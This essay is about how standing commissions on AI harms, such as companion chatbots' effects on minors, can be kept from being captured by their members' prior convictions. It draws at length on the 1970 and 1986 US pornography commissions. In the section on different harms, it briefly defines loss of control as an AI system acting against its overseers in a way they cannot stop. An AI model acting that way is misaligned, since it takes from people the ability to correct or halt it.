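# Designing Standing Expert Commissions on AI Harms That Resist Capture by Prior Convictions

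## What a standing commission on AI harms is, and what capture means

In 1970 the US Commission on Obscenity and Pornography reported that it could not conclude from its data that erotic material was a significant cause of crime. In 1986 a second national commission, appointed by the US Attorney General, reported that some pornography helps cause sexual violence. Time's *Sex Busters* called this result "diametrically opposed" to the earlier one. Governments and international bodies are now appointing panels to say what harm artificial intelligence (AI) does, so it matters again how two official panels reached opposite answers to much the same question.

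### Commissions, findings and recommendations

An expert commission is a group that a public body appoints to assess the evidence on a question and report on it, with or without recommendations. Its mandate is the legal text that sets its question, powers, budget and timetable. A standing commission continues from report to report, while an ad hoc commission dissolves after a single report, as both pornography commissions did.

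Governments have mixed reasons for appointing such bodies. Johnson (1971), a sociologist who had worked on the research staff of the 1970 commission, described federal commissions in *The Pornography Report* as a way of handling "political hot potatoes". In Johnson's account, the government shows concern, puts off a decision for about two years, and hopes the issue will have cooled by the time the report arrives.

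A better reason to make an AI commission permanent is that a single report ages quickly. The drawback of permanence is that members writing a second report already have a position to defend from their first.

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) is close to a standing expert commission, but politicians hold the seats and staff do the research. It is a permanent agency of the state legislature with 12 elected members and, currently, two full-time staff, as its chief policy analyst explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*.

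A finding is a statement about what is the case, such as whether a product causes a harm. A recommendation is a statement about what should be done, and it needs value judgements as well as findings. In JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of companionship and minors, the staff found little scientific evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population. They recommended legislation anyway, because some users had suffered extreme harm and the companies had not shown enough voluntary commitment to safety. That recommendation rests on a judgement that waiting for better evidence would be worse than acting without it, and a reader could accept every finding and still reject that judgement. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology think tank, weighed the harms differently and opposed blanket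 bans for fear of cutting children off from useful tools. When a commission mixes findings with recommendations, outsiders can't tell whether its members disagree about the facts or about what to do.

### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. The economist George Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this line to the big technology companies. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later offered a stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, under which an industry captures regulation when it consistently turns the rules away from the public interest and towards its own through its own intent and action. Carpenter has conceded on ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define and that scholars have not agreed on the warning signs.

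A commission issues findings rather than rules, so a different test of capture works better. It is captured when an interest, an appointing official or its members' prior convictions determine its findings, and those findings would hardly change if the evidence did. The test is whether the same members would have written a different report if the studies they received had pointed the other way. Nobody can run that experiment on a real commission, so in practice one has to judge from its rules and record. But the test avoids disputes over what the public interest is, and it separates capture from error. A captured commission can be right by luck, and one whose findings please the industry or its opponents may have followed the evidence.

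A conflict of interest is a financial or career stake in the outcome, while a prior conviction is a settled view on the commission's question that a member held before reviewing its evidence. A person can have either without the other. For example, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) was written by researchers at Crisis Text Line, which offers crisis support by text message. The paper calls for better connections between young people at risk and crisis resources. If one of the researchers joined a commission, their job at Crisis Text Line would belong on the disclosure form, but it would not show whether they had already decided that chatbots are dangerous.

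### Three routes to capture

The familiar kind of capture is by industry. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of how the EU enforces its law on online platforms, draws on interviews about the expert groups that advise the European Commission. In some groups, industry representatives helped draft the agenda of key events and had a disproportionate share of the votes on the year's priorities. In another, they attended and listened but declined to answer questions. A commission on AI would be vulnerable to the same problems because AI companies know far more about their products than outsiders do and have far more money.

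Appointment capture happens through the official who creates the commission, who usually chooses the members and often words the question. Either power can be enough to capture the commission. According to McLawhorn's *Summary of the Report by the Attorney General's Commission on Pornography* (2007), the Attorney General asked the 1986 commission to study the impact of pornography and also to recommend "more effective ways in which the spread of pornography could be contained". A panel that found no harm would have had little reason to make such recommendations.

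Conviction capture can happen without a company or a scheming official. If enough members arrive with the same settled view, they can read the evidence in good faith and still end up with the view they started with. An Oxford University Press text for students describes the 1986 panel as "staffed primarily by noted social conservatives" and adds that its conclusions surprised no one. Critics of the 1970 commission made a similar charge from the other side, tracing its research on effects to the chairman's own scholarly papers and to the influence of the American Civil Liberties Union. Johnson thought that criticism needlessly personal, but wrote that commissioners are less likely to behave as fact-finders than as "case-builders". Writers on regulation have begun to recognize this kind of capture too. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on regulating language models, takes up the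 view that capture also includes "intellectual, ideological, or political forms of dominance".

The routes to capture can combine. An official who wants a certain answer does not need to pressure anyone if they can appoint people who already believe it. But convictions can also capture a commission by accident, when the field that supplies its experts leans one way.

Most of the usual safeguards deal with industry capture. Members disclose their shares, grants and employers, and people with a stake recuse themselves from votes or can't join at all. These rules have wide support. Oweke reports in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that when governments negotiated the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, they argued over how much influence they should have but broadly agreed that it should be independent from big technology companies. Yet these rules don't address prior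 convictions, which members can't give up before the first meeting the way they can sell shares. A campaigner who has spent ten years arguing for a ban on companion chatbots, and has never taken money from anyone with a stake, passes every check. So does an academic who has spent ten years calling such worries hysteria.

Strictly excluding industry can make conviction capture somewhat more likely, because it removes people who know the products and may leave the commission to those with the firmest views about them. The study of the European expert groups does not recommend strict exclusion, and suggests inviting industry representatives as outside experts when a group needs them.

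### Why AI harms invite conviction capture

A commission could get the boiling point of water right whatever its members believed beforehand, but prior convictions matter when the evidence is too weak to overrule them. Suppose one member puts the probability that companion chatbots harm teenagers at 90% and another puts it at 10%. A study then produces a result that is twice as likely if the chatbots do harm as if they do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, doubles each member's odds, which moves the first to about 95% and the second to about 18%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same study, yet they still disagree about whether the chatbots do harm. If the result had been a hundred times as likely under harm, they would have ended at 99.9% and 92% and mostly agreed.

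Research on chatbots mostly offers the weaker sort of evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, much of what is known comes from short studies or from the companies themselves. Zuromski and colleagues found that nearly all studies of chatbots and youth suicide risk use prompts written by researchers, and that none follows real young users over time.

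Both members could find support for their views in one of the longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start was associated with heavier use later, which was associated with lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. A member convinced of harm can point to a year of data and a plausible mechanism. A sceptic can reply that 63% of the sample did not return and that the effects running through sustained use are tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale. The sceptic may add that the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so people whose lives went badly that year may have withdrawn from friends before turning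 to the chatbot. Both readings are reasonable. The paper also cites earlier studies in which companions eased loneliness and others that link them to more of it.

Even basic figures, such as how many young people use chatbots for mental health support, vary. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary students in England said they did. An American survey cited by JCOTS put the share of young people using generative AI for mental health advice at 13.1%. The surveys cover different countries and word their questions differently, and the American sample includes people aged 18 and over, who use it more. A commission member who wants the problem to look large or small can therefore cite a credible figure.

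Meanwhile, the products keep changing. JCOTS warned that the same chatbot can perform significantly differently in 2022 and 2024, so older results may not be reliable. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in 2025, partway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. Anything a commission now learned about teenagers on that service before the change would concern a product the company no longer offers them.

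Experts have taken positions before the evidence has settled, perhaps unavoidably. In August 2026, when OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens was still new, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) collected their doubts. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, called companion products "reckless" experiments, and *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) treats them as a threat to public health. On the other side, Ambrose warned policymakers against "moral panic". *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (Schleider and Morris, 2026) holds that the question is no longer whether adolescents should use general-purpose chatbots for support but how to shape them. In October 2026, psychologists and civil society leaders met in North Carolina and set a joint agenda for research and policy, according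 to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026).

None of this is misconduct, because people who study a subject form views about it, and some of those views will be correct. An official looking for members who know the field will find that many of the best candidates have already stated their views publicly. A rule that barred them all would leave a commission of people who had thought little about the subject.

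### Different harms need different evidence

"AI harms" covers several separate allegations. The claim that chatbots harm the minors who use them is about health and development, and researchers can in principle test it as they would test any exposure, by following users for years or assigning some to use the product less.

Fraud and deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) show up in police reports and bank losses, so counting the cases is feasible. It is harder to show that the criminals used AI and would not have managed without it. For harm at work, such as lost jobs or lower pay, a commission would use employment and wage records to compare occupations that AI affects with others that it does not, while trying to subtract the effects of an ordinary recession.

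Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. It differs from the other harms because its catastrophic form has not happened, so there are no victims to survey or trends to plot. A commission would have to work from laboratory tests, small incidents, and arguments about what more capable systems would do.

A commission could defensibly accept only long-term studies of outcomes when it assesses chatbots, but under that rule it couldn't report on loss of control until too late for its findings to matter. Allowing expert argument about the future would address that problem, but it would also let a commission on chatbots skip measurements it could have made. A single set of evidence rules for all AI harms is therefore likely to prejudge some of the answers, so a commission with a broad remit needs separate rules for each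 kind of harm.

### A commission on companion chatbots

A hypothetical case makes the design problems easier to see. A government has asked a national standing commission of 15 members whether AI companion chatbots harm users under 18. The Congressional Research Service describes companion chatbots as designed to foster a personal, ongoing relationship with the user, and gives Character.AI and Replika as examples.

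That description depends on an unstated choice about what counts as an AI companion. In one survey that JCOTS cites, 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI, the only product on the list that its maker sells as a companion. In another, 72% had used AI companions. JCOTS decided that the distinction between companions and general chatbots used for company matters little for policy. Whoever words the question for the 15 members will decide which of these populations they study.

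If a simple majority of a fifteen-member commission can adopt a finding, eight members who share a conviction can decide the findings of both the first report and the next, whatever the other seven think of the evidence.

The government has to write the mandate first, ideally before anyone knows who will serve, because an official who already has members in mind can tailor it to them. The rules for appointing, removing and replacing members come next, followed by the choice of members, which should take account of their interests and opinions. The commission must then fix its rules of evidence before it opens the studies, since members who have seen the results know which side each rule would favour. It can deliberate, vote and record its disagreements only after that. Outsiders need a way to check, with each report, whether new evidence can still change the commission's views.

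## The 1970 and 1986 pornography commissions: members, money, methods and findings

### The 1970 commission

The US Congress created the first pornography commission through *Public Law 90-100* (1967), after three similar Senate bills had died in the House of Representatives. The commission's four duties were to analyse the obscenity laws and recommend definitions; find out how the material was sold and in what volume; study its effect on the public and its relationship to crime; and recommend whatever action it thought necessary "to regulate effectively the flow of such traffic" without interfering with constitutional rights. The wording of the fourth duty favoured regulation, but members could still decide that little was necessary.

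Congress also asked for members with expert knowledge and named professions including psychiatry, sociology, criminology and law. It allowed the commission to pay universities for research on whether obscene material causes antisocial behaviour. The American Library Association had objected to an earlier version of the bill because members would have had to rely on hearings and consultations instead of scientific studies.

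President Lyndon B. Johnson named the 18 members of the 1970 commission in January 1968. They were a law school dean, five other lawyers, three sociologists, two psychiatrists, three clergymen, two professors, a librarian and a paperback publisher, according to *Obscenity and pornography*, a master's thesis on the commission (Gould, 2010). The dean, William Lockhart of the University of Minnesota, became chairman. The commission had about $2 million, a staff of 22 and two years to work, starting in July 1968.

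Members divided into four working panels, on law, on traffic and distribution, on effects, and on "positive approaches" such as sex education. Johnson, the sociologist on the research staff, reports that 40% of the research budget went to effects, 25% to the trade, 20% to positive approaches and 15% to law. When the commission published a progress report in July 1969, Morton Hill, a Jesuit priest on the legal panel, added remarks complaining that the effects studies had left the legal work short of money. He thought legal work should get a third of the total. Sixteen other members replied that legal research cost less than social science.

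Hill also wanted public hearings. The majority put them off until the end because they did not expect testimony to be a good source of accurate data. They then invited 55 witnesses, of whom 31 came. They kept their discussions confidential. Hill and Winfrey Link, a Methodist minister, held their own hearings, at which 27 people spoke against obscenity.

The 1970 commission put most of its effort into commissioned research. Walseth (1987), in a Portland newspaper article, reports more than fifty studies, and the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography (1971) published the research in nine technical volumes. The staff began by listing the effects that people attributed to pornography. The list in Johnson's article has 36 entries: 26 harms (from homicide to "ennui"), four neutral effects and six benefits.

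A national survey asked adults what they thought the law should allow. According to Gould, 60% thought adults should be free to read or view explicit material, while only 7% would have extended that to people aged 16 and under. Johnson reports that about half of adults would have leaned towards allowing the material if they had felt sure it was harmless, and that eight in ten would have opposed it if convinced that it did harm. For much of the public, then, the policy question depended on whether the material did harm, and Johnson gives this as one reason for studying effects at such length.

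The exposure experiments were meant to answer the factual question directly. In one, subjects saw erotic material on 15 days over three weeks, and their arousal and interest fell markedly. Critics called this result obvious, and Johnson replied that it had not been obvious to anyone before the experiment. The short duration is a better objection. Irving Lehrman, a rabbi on the commission, wrote that the studies had not left time for long-term effects to appear, and the two psychiatrists acknowledged that the studies were short and that nobody had repeated them. Other studies found that people with more liberal attitudes to sex had usually seen more erotica, but we can't tell from that correlation whether the erotica changed their attitudes or their attitudes led them to the erotica.

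The 1970 commission worded its conclusion on crime carefully. In the text that Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint in *The President's Commission on Obscenity and Pornography*, members wrote that empirical research "has found no evidence to date" that explicit material plays "a significant role in the causation of delinquent or criminal behavior" among young people or adults. This means only that research had not found evidence of a sizable effect by 1970. Later in the text, when members argue for changing the law, they drop "to date" and add deviancy and severe emotional disturbance to the list of harms.

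The 1970 commission recommended repealing every federal, state and local law against selling sexual material to consenting adults. It recommended keeping restrictions on selling explicit pictures to the young, on public displays and on unsolicited advertisements, and it called for a massive sex education programme. Its reasons for repeal included the vagueness of the legal tests for obscenity and the value Americans place on choosing what they read. It offered no definition of obscenity for adults, although Congress had asked for one. Freeman Lewis, the paperback publisher, argued that nobody could write one that would work in law.

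Twelve members voted for the recommendations, five voted against and one abstained. Two of the sociologists, Otto Larsen and Marvin Wolfgang, thought the recommendations too restrictive and wanted no special laws on obscenity. Hill and Link thought them too permissive. They called the majority's report "a Magna Carta for the pornographer" and accused Lockhart and the commission's general counsel of steering it towards the views of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a free-speech group to which they said both men had ties. Link also said the leadership had kept dissenting views out of the text.

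Charles Keating went further than either of them. The founder of Citizens for Decent Literature, a campaign against pornography, he was President Richard Nixon's only appointee, replacing a member who had left to become an ambassador. He took no part in the panels and refused to vote. In September 1970 he went to court to stop publication and won a temporary restraining order. The two sides settled when Lockhart agreed to hand over the documents Keating wanted for a full dissent, and the White House assigned speechwriter Patrick Buchanan to help write it. The dissent charged that the majority was "dedicated to a position of complete moral anarchy", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Commission on Obscenity and Pornography*. By Gould's page counts, this dissent and the one by Hill and Link fill 245 of the report's 646 pages.

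Politicians had made up their minds before they could read the 1970 commission's report. The White House disowned the work in August, a month before publication, and Attorney General John Mitchell said that pornography should be banned even if it was harmless, a position that no study of its effects could refute. In October the Senate voted 60 to 5 to reject the findings and recommendations. Nixon (1970), in *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Obscenity and Pornography*, called the conclusions "morally bankrupt" and argued that if bad books did no lasting harm to character, great books could do it no good. According to The New Republic, no state repealed its obscenity laws, though police enforced them less and less.

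### The 1986 commission

Attorney General William French Smith established the second commission in February 1985, at President Ronald Reagan's request. He set it up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law that requires federal advisory panels to be fairly balanced and generally open to the public. Its charter asked members to determine the "nature, extent, and impact on society" of pornography and to recommend better ways to contain its spread while respecting constitutional guarantees.

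Smith's successor, Edwin Meese, announced the 11 members in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meese Names Panel to Study Pornography*, Meese argued that a new inquiry was overdue because pornography had become more violent and because cable television and video recorders had brought it into the home. Henry Hudson, a county prosecutor from Virginia, took the chair. The others were:

- a federal judge, a Dallas lawyer and a professor of constitutional law;
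- a priest who ran shelters for runaways, and James Dobson, a psychologist and broadcaster who headed the group Focus on the Family;
- a city councillor from Arizona and the head of a network of child-abuse councils;
- a forensic psychiatrist, a clinical psychologist and a magazine editor.

The 1986 commission had one year, $500,000 and, by The New Republic's count, a staff of nine. Members estimated that the earlier commission's budget had been nearly sixteen times as large after adjusting for inflation. That looks too high. If the earlier budget was $2 million, it was four times as large before inflation, and prices had roughly tripled since 1967, so the adjusted ratio would be twelve or thirteen. The New Republic gives the later budget as $400,000, without explaining the difference. On any of these figures, the commission could not afford original research, which members said they regretted.

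The 1986 commission could afford hearings, and it held six between June 1985 and January 1986. The first was in Washington, and the others covered law enforcement in Chicago, behavioural science in Houston, the industry in Los Angeles, child pornography in Miami and organised crime in New York. The New Republic counted 208 witnesses, including 68 police officers, 30 people who appeared as victims and 14 representatives of anti-pornography groups. Members conceded that the testimony was lopsided, since few people would publicly defend material that was often illegal and widely despised. They also held their working sessions in public, which they found constraining.

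In March 1986 the staff produced a draft of about 1,200 pages, including 200 pages of unverified testimony from victims. Frederick Schauer, the law professor, told his colleagues he could not imagine signing anything like its section on constitutional law. In six weeks he wrote a 211-page replacement, which became the basis of the published text. So the most closely argued part of the report was largely one member's work, though he tried to take account of the others' views.

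The Meese Commission sorted pornography into four classes and reached a different conclusion on each. Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint much of the commission's text in *Meese Commission on Pornography*.

The finding on sexually violent material has two steps. Laboratory and clinical studies had linked exposure to such material with more aggression towards women, and members assumed that more aggression of this kind across a large population would mean more sexual violence. They concluded, "unanimously and confidently", that the evidence strongly supported a causal link between substantial exposure and "antisocial acts of sexual violence" and perhaps, among some groups, unlawful acts as well. The experiments bear only on the first step. Since no one could ethically run a trial that counted rapes, the second step had to rest on clinical evidence and what members called common sense.

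The 1986 commission reached similar conclusions about material that was degrading but not violent, though with "less confidence" and "more in the way of assumption". Few studies had looked at such material separately, so a great deal depended on the definition of degrading. Members included anything that showed people, usually women, as existing solely for the sexual satisfaction of others. The New Republic objected that Schauer's draft had widened the category to include magazines such as Playboy. Members thought it covered most of the pornography on sale.

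The 1986 commissioners found that the evidence weighed slightly against any link between sexual violence and material that was neither violent nor degrading. They could not agree whether this material did moral harm, but they all thought most of it was bad for children. They saw nothing harmful in nudity itself but disagreed about the more provocative poses.

The claim of unanimity about violent material is hard to reconcile with what some members said at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *More Vigorous Smut Prosecution Urged* reported that three of the 11 rejected the key finding that pornography and crime are linked. One of them, clinical psychologist Judith Becker, told the newspaper that no social science data had shown a causal connection between even violent pornography and crime. The careful distinction between "antisocial" and "unlawful" acts may have made formal agreement possible.

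Becker and Ellen Levine, the magazine editor, wrote a joint dissent. They complained that members had too little time and money and had asked for more without success, and that the pictures shown at hearings were unrepresentatively violent. The Los Angeles Times' *Meese Panel Asks Porn Crackdown* quotes them as saying, "No self-respecting investigator would accept conclusions based on such a study". They worried about sexually violent material and favoured prosecuting it, but held that the research did not establish a causal link even for that material. They also passed on a letter from Murray Straus, whose research on magazine circulation and rape rates the commission had used, protesting that his work was being misinterpreted. According to The New Republic, Edward Donnerstein, another researcher whose findings the commission relied on, rejected its interpretation of his experiments.

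The commission made 92 recommendations, most of them for tougher law enforcement, such as a national task force on obscenity and felony charges for second offences. It also endorsed boycotts and pickets by citizens. But members agreed to spare books without pictures from prosecution unless they involved child pornography, over the objections of Dobson and of Hudson, who would have left the decision to each community.

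Religious groups and anti-pornography campaigners applauded the report, while the ACLU said that a biased commission had produced a lopsided one. Meese considered the money well spent and said that department officials would advise him on next steps in two to four weeks. The commission had already influenced a major retailer months earlier. In February 1986 the commission's executive director wrote to large companies, saying that it had received testimony accusing them of selling pornography and inviting them to reply. A few weeks later the owner of the 7-Eleven chain took Playboy and Penthouse off its shelves.

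### The two commissions side by side

| | 1970 commission | 1986 commission |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Congress, by statute, in 1967 | Attorney General Smith, at Reagan's request, in 1985 |
| Appointments | President Johnson; Nixon chose one replacement | Attorney General Meese announced the members |
| Mandate | Study effects, including any relationship to crime; recommend action needed to regulate the trade | Determine the impact on society; recommend better ways to contain the spread |
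| Members | 18, a third of them lawyers, with three sociologists and two psychiatrists | 11, four of them lawyers, with two psychologists and a psychiatrist |
| Time | Two years | One year |
| Money and staff | About $2 million; 22 staff | $500,000; nine staff |
| Hearings | Two, at the end; 31 witnesses | Six, in six cities; 208 witnesses |
| Original research | More than 50 studies | None |
| Finding on crime or violence | No evidence to date of a significant causal role in crime | Causal link to sexual violence for violent material and, less confidently, for degrading material |
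| Main recommendation | Repeal the laws against sale to consenting adults | Enforce and strengthen the obscenity laws |
| Dissent | Five against and one abstention; two long dissents | Joint dissent by Becker and Levine; Hudson and Dobson wanted a harder line on some points |
| Reception | Senate rejected it 60 to 5; Nixon repudiated it | Meese called the money well spent; civil liberties groups and some of the researchers it used objected |

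The last row could mislead, because an administration's reaction to a report is a poor guide to the report's quality. Each report suited some people's views and offended other people.

### What members thought before they started

Gould's biographies show that at least three of the 1970 commission's 18 members had clearly taken positions on pornography before they joined. Lockhart had been publishing on obscenity law since 1940 and held that the Constitution protected everything short of hard-core pornography, Hill had helped found the campaign group Morality in Media, and Keating had founded a campaign group of his own. Two others come close. Link had chaired a Tennessee subcommittee on obscene literature, and Frederick Wagman, the librarian, had urged his profession to set up a legal defence fund. The New Republic's count of two or three members with public positions therefore seems low.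 The magazine gave that figure in 1986 to make the earlier commission look open-minded beside the later one.

Four more members worked for businesses with a possible interest in the outcome: the broadcaster CBS, the film industry's trade association, Pocket Books and a news agency in Atlanta. Members in the minority alleged that nearly all of the majority had ties to the book and film trade. The biographies do not support this, but four out of 18 is still a substantial number, and a count of public positions would not include them.

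In their note on the 1970 report, Gillman and colleagues make the much stronger claim that most members began by favouring stricter regulation and that a year of study changed their minds. If true, this would be the best evidence from either commission that research can overcome prior convictions. But they cite no source for it, and they wrongly describe the commission as a response to *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, when Congress had already created it by law in 1967. The commission also had two years, not one. The changes of mind that Gould records went the other way. Lehrman and Cathryn Spelts, an English professor, drew back from the majority's recommendations near the end.

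Carole Vance in The Nation and Robert Scheer in Playboy each sorted the 1986 commission's 11 members into seven hardliners and four moderates. Both had followed the commission in person, but Playboy was among the magazines whose sales it threatened, and this tally comes second-hand from Walseth, who shared their low opinion of the members. The New Republic, drawing on a manuscript by two reporters from a magazine in the Penthouse group, counted six members with established records of supporting government action against sexual books and films. Vance and Scheer put Schauer among the moderates, while The New Republic included him in the six because he had argued in law reviews that the Constitution did not protect pornography.

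Some of the evidence of prior bias doesn't depend on hostile reporters. Hudson had met Reagan in 1983 and urged a national campaign against pornography. Harold Lezar, the Dallas lawyer, had helped choose the members while working for Attorney General Smith, then became one, and told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped the report would bring more vigorous prosecutions. Becker and Levine wrote that every member, themselves included, had arrived with prior bias. But Park Dietz, the forensic psychiatrist and one of the seven supposed hardliners, wrote that the morality of pornography had been far from his mind when he joined and that he was astonished to find it a moral concern by the last meeting.

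Nobody appears to have asked either commission's members to write down their views at the start, so all of these counts were reconstructed later, mostly by people who already disliked one of the reports.

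## Why the two commissions reached opposite conclusions

The two sets of findings conflict less than the public reaction suggested. The 1986 members held that violent pornography contributed to some assaults. That could be true even though the 1970 members looked for evidence that pornography was a significant cause of crime and did not find it. The two groups nearly agreed about material that was neither violent nor degrading. They disagreed more sharply about degrading material and the law.

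The two commissions may have reached opposite conclusions because they had different members and mandates, pornography had changed, researchers had run new experiments, and the 1986 commission used a looser standard of proof.

### Members and mandates

The members' influence is best judged from disagreements within each commission, because colleagues there had the same mandate, studies and deadline. In 1986 Dietz read the experiments on violent pornography and wrote that a population exposed to such material commits more acts of sexual brutality than it otherwise would, while Becker and Levine dissented. Becker and Dietz had both spent their careers studying sexual offenders, so a difference in expertise does not explain the split. The 1970 split followed members' earlier positions more closely. Hill and Keating, who rejected what twelve colleagues accepted, had each helped found a campaign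 against pornography.

But some members with firm views signed findings that conflicted with those views. Hudson, the prosecutor who had urged Reagan to mount a national campaign, wrote that from a purely social scientific perspective there was "no cogent evidence" that non-violent, non-degrading material had a mainly negative effect on behaviour. He still called some of this material socially harmful because it undermined the family, so the research changed the reason he gave more than it changed his verdict. Diane Cusack, the Arizona councillor, signed the same report even though she believed that regular use of obscene material harmed everyone who used it.

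The mandates look like a weaker explanation, at least for the findings. Both covered the link between pornography and antisocial behaviour and how to control the trade. The 1970 members still recommended repealing most of the law, so a mandate that leans towards regulation does not force a panel to recommend it.

The 1986 mandate probably had more influence on the recommendations. Members wrote that because the Attorney General had appointed them, law enforcement took up much of their hearings and deliberations. Becker and Levine thought the central issues were health and welfare, and wanted the National Institute of Mental Health to set up committees to research them. A panel that answered to a health department would probably have produced fewer than 92 recommendations on obscenity law.

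### The material on sale

The 1986 members justified departing from the earlier report by arguing that its conclusions were least reliable on violent material, because its inquiries had included little of it. This criticism is partly fair. According to Johnson, the 1970 commission did count scenes with whips, belts or spankings among the themes it studied, but it published a single conclusion on crime for explicit material as a whole.

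Whether violent pornography had become more common is less certain. The 1986 commission's members described it as increasingly prevalent without counting it. Deanne Tilton, the panel's child-abuse specialist, pointed out that nobody had surveyed what shops and cinemas offered, so it was "only conjecture" that most obscene material was degrading. Researchers who had counted disagreed with each other. Neil Malamuth and Barry Spinner found that violent sexual pictures in Playboy and Penthouse became more frequent in the mid-1970s, while Joseph Scott and Steven Cuvelier, studying Playboy over a longer period, found such pictures rare and saw no lasting rise. *The Attorney General's Commission on Pornography* (Linz, Penrod and Donnerstein, 1987) cites both counts.

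Even a large change of this kind could justify a new finding only about violent material, so it would not explain why the later commission was stricter about ordinary material.

### The new experiments

The research had changed a great deal since 1970. In an experiment that Edward Donnerstein and Leonard Berkowitz published in 1981, a woman working with the researchers angered some male students and treated others neutrally. Each man then watched a film, after which he could give her what he believed were electric shocks. Men who had seen a rape scene that showed the victim coming to enjoy it gave stronger shocks even if the woman had not angered them. A version in which the victim suffers throughout had this effect only on men who were already angry.

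Malamuth and James Check ran an experiment closer to everyday life. They sent students to a campus cinema on two evenings to see either ordinary films or two mainstream features that present sexual violence as having good results. Several days later the students filled in a seemingly unrelated survey in class. Men who had seen the violent features were more accepting of violence against women than men who had seen the ordinary films. Women showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, which could have been chance.

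Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that portraying rape as enjoyable affects how some men think and, briefly in a laboratory, how they act, though neither measured sexual violence. The 1970 commission had no evidence this specific.

The experiments on non-violent pornography contradicted one another. Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant showed students explicit films every week for six weeks. Some weeks later, the students who had seen the most recommended shorter prison terms for a rapist than those who had seen none. Daniel Linz, in a doctoral thesis, showed students two or five full-length, non-violent X-rated films and then a simulated rape trial. The films did not change the students' attitudes to the rapist or the victim. Students who had watched violent R-rated films, which contained far less sex, judged the trial very differently.

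The commission dealt with the contradiction by separating degrading material from other non-violent material. On this view, the first does harm and the second mostly does not. The commission suggested that Zillmann had used degrading films, and quoted his description of their theme: "He is ready to take. She is ready to be taken." The distinction was plausible, and Donnerstein himself thought that films showing women as sexual objects might provoke aggression. But members drew it after the studies were finished, and most of the studies had not been designed to test it. The distinction also fits Linz's result badly. If most commercial pornography was degrading, as members believed, then Linz's X-rated films probably were too, and they had no effect.

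Bruce Ritter, the priest who ran shelters for runaways, argued at length in a personal statement that Linz's study deserved "extreme caution". He objected that the exposure was short, that a mock trial was an indirect measure, and that the violent films might only have shocked students who were not used to them. These objections are reasonable, but Ritter was much less critical of studies that pointed to harm. When Check found that men shown non-degrading erotica scored between the unexposed men and those shown violent pornography, and did not differ significantly from either group, Ritter noted that their scores were slightly closer to those of the violent group.

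### From evidence to findings in 1986

Chapter 5 of the 1986 report explains how the commission got from evidence to findings, so readers can see where members' prior convictions could have affected the result.

They began by defining harm to include more than physical or financial injury, and held that a community or a moral environment could be harmed even if no particular person in it was. For some members the most important harms were moral ones, and no study could have provided evidence against a harm defined this way. The chapter refers to acts that people must condemn "because conscience demands it". Almost the same sentence appears in Dietz's personal statement, in a section that Hudson, Dobson, Lezar, Cusack and the judge, Edward Garcia, endorsed. The chapter attributes this view to some members, but those six were a majority of the eleven.

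Members then separated things that are harmful in themselves, such as rape, from things that are harmful because of what they lead to. For pornography, they had to ask whether the supposed result was bad and then whether pornography caused it. When the supposed result was rape, only the causal question mattered, because nobody disputes that rape is bad. Members could not agree on whether results such as sex outside marriage were bad, and they said so instead of taking a vote.

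Members next considered the standard of proof. They refused to require "conclusive" evidence because, they argued, no causal claim ever meets that standard and people who demand it usually dislike the conclusion. They also refused to accept bare assertions. Instead, they used a sliding scale, requiring less proof to state that something is harmful than to recommend restricting it, and the most proof to recommend criminal penalties. This is sensible, since a mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken prosecution.

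But they never marked any points on the scale. They considered the standards that courts use, such as the preponderance of the evidence or proof beyond reasonable doubt, but decided that these did not transfer easily and chose to rely on ordinary words such as "convinced", "satisfied" and "concluded". Readers can't tell from these words whether members thought a claim 55% or 95% likely to be true, and the members couldn't tell whether they meant the same thing by them. Schauer wrote the draft behind the chapter in the spring of 1986, after the hearings. If members had agreed on a standard before they saw the evidence, they did not publish it.

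They admitted every type of evidence and gave reasons for trusting each one to a different degree. They discounted sex offenders who blamed pornography, because people tend to look outside themselves for the causes of their behaviour. They thought clinicians could show that a problem existed but not how common it was. They listened to police officers who said that sex offenders owned unusual amounts of pornography, and accepted that correlations alone could not establish a cause. They noted that most experiments used male college students. Much of this is careful, and better than its reputation. What the chapter lacks is a rule for combining the types, and members acknowledged that they had not all relied on the same ones:

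- Some found particular studies persuasive that left others unmoved.
- Some gave most weight to one type of evidence and some to another.
- No member necessarily accepted or rejected any single item in full.

So eleven people could sign a finding for eleven different reasons, and some of those reasons might not have survived a discussion.

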